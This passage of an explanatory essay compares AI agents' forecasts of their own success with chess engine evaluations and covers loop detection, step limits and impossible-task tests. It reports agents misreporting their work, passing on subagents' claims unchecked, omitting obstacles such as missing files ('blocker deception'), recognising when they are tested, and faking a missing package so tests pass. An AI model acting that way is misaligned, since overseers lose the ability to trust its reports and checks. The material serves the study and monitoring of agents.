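False claims can also spread from one agent to another. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic has acknowledged that its model Opus 5 can pass on claims from the agents working under it without checking them. A manager agent that does this resembles an alpha-beta search, which carries a wrong evaluation up the tree unchanged.

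### Obstacles left out of the report

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the problem, which it calls "blocker deception".

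The agent had already run into the obstacle, so this error differs from a wrong forecast. In a fortress, a chess engine's search may have found nothing that contradicts its score. Here, the record of the agent's work contained the contradiction, but the agent left it out of its report. A program or a second model could therefore find it by reading the record. The effect of the extra instructions suggests that the models could report the obstacles but often didn't.

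The result is a reason not to assume that more capable models will report their work more honestly. The tests may also understate the problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

### Agents stuck in loops

An agent that wrongly expects to succeed may keep working on a hopeless task until something stops it. Suppose that in the earlier example an ordinary task takes 20 steps, but the agent spends 500 steps on each of the 20 hopeless ones. The hopeless tasks are 2% of the total but use about a third of all steps.

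Some agents repeat themselves. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its attempts, and another did so in 28.9%. In one case, the agent sent the command to go north three times. Consecutive reasoning steps shared more than 75% of their words in 3.6% of the first model's attempts and 55.3% of the second's. So in at least a quarter of its attempts, the second model repeated its reasoning without making the same call three times in a row.

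The simplest protection is a limit on the number of steps. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists such limits in several common software packages for building agents, one of which comes with a warning that turning the limit off may cause infinite loops. With a limit of 50 steps, the 20 hopeless tasks would use about 5% of all steps instead of a third, but the agent would also fail every solvable task that needs more than 50.

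A more selective method looks for repeated actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one that computes a short code, or hash, from each tool call and its arguments. It reports a loop if the same code appears twice within W steps:

hash(a_i) = hash(a_j), with 0 < j − i ≤ W.

Comparing calls in this way takes almost no computation, and *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that it caught stuck agents within three repetitions, much sooner than the step limits the developers had used before.

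A check for repeated identical calls can flag an agent that is working normally and miss one that is stuck. A coding agent may have good reason to run the same tests after every change. An agent can also be stuck without repeating a call exactly, for example if it searches for a missing file under one name after another. A chess attacker avoids repetition in the same way, by moving the queen to a new square each time.

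The *Guide* also suggests checking whether anything has changed over the last few steps. That requires deciding what counts as progress. An agent that has read 30 files without editing any may be stuck, or it may be about to find the bug. An agent that keeps editing a file and undoing the edit changes something at every step but makes no progress.

Some agents don't stop when they have succeeded. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents in simulated physical environments. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 attempts but failed to report it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report success in only four attempts. A program that checked the goal after every step could have stopped these attempts as soon as the agent succeeded, whereas a step limit would only have ended them later.

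### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers can make a task impossible by removing a tool or file that the agent needs, so that the true chance of success is zero. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) uses such tasks to measure the false continue rate, the share of impossible tasks on which an agent carries on instead of stopping. It also counts the tokens (pieces of text) that an agent uses before it stops or fails, which shows how many an early warning would save.

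Impossible tasks also reveal cheating. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that if a task has no valid solution, any reported success must come from an unintended shortcut. For instance, an agent might write a fake version of a missing software package so that the tests pass. An automated check of the final state would then accept the result unless it also checked for the fake package.

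As with fortresses, a fair test also needs matching tasks that are possible. Otherwise, an agent that always gave up would get a perfect score.

### Where the comparison with chess fails

In chess, the fifty-move rule turns a lack of progress into a draw, which shows that an evaluator was wrong to predict a win. Most tasks have no such rule. An agent that reaches its step limit has failed that attempt, but it might have succeeded with ten more steps or on a second try. The developer chose the limit, so the failure doesn't prove that the task was hopeless.

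Captures and pawn moves are also easy to count and impossible to undo. Few tasks have such a clear sign of progress. The rules of a task can change while the agent works, for example when a website goes offline or the user asks for something else.

Chess evaluations and agents' forecasts also estimate different things. The true value of a chess position assumes best play by both sides. An agent's forecast is about whether that particular agent will succeed, so a forecast of 95% can be far too high even if the task is solvable. The forecasts also changed during the work, whereas Rybka's scores stayed flat in a fortress. They rose for the Sonnet models and fell for the three models in the later experiment, but neither change made them reliable.

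The biggest practical difference is that an agent's estimate of its chances is harder to check than a chess engine's evaluation. An engine can play a position out many times without consequences, or sometimes look up the result in a tablebase. An agent that sends emails or changes a company's records can't safely try a task ten times to see how often it succeeds. Even SWE-bench results are easy to check only because a programmer had already fixed each bug and written tests for the fix, and someone who gives an agent a new bug has neither the fix nor the tests.
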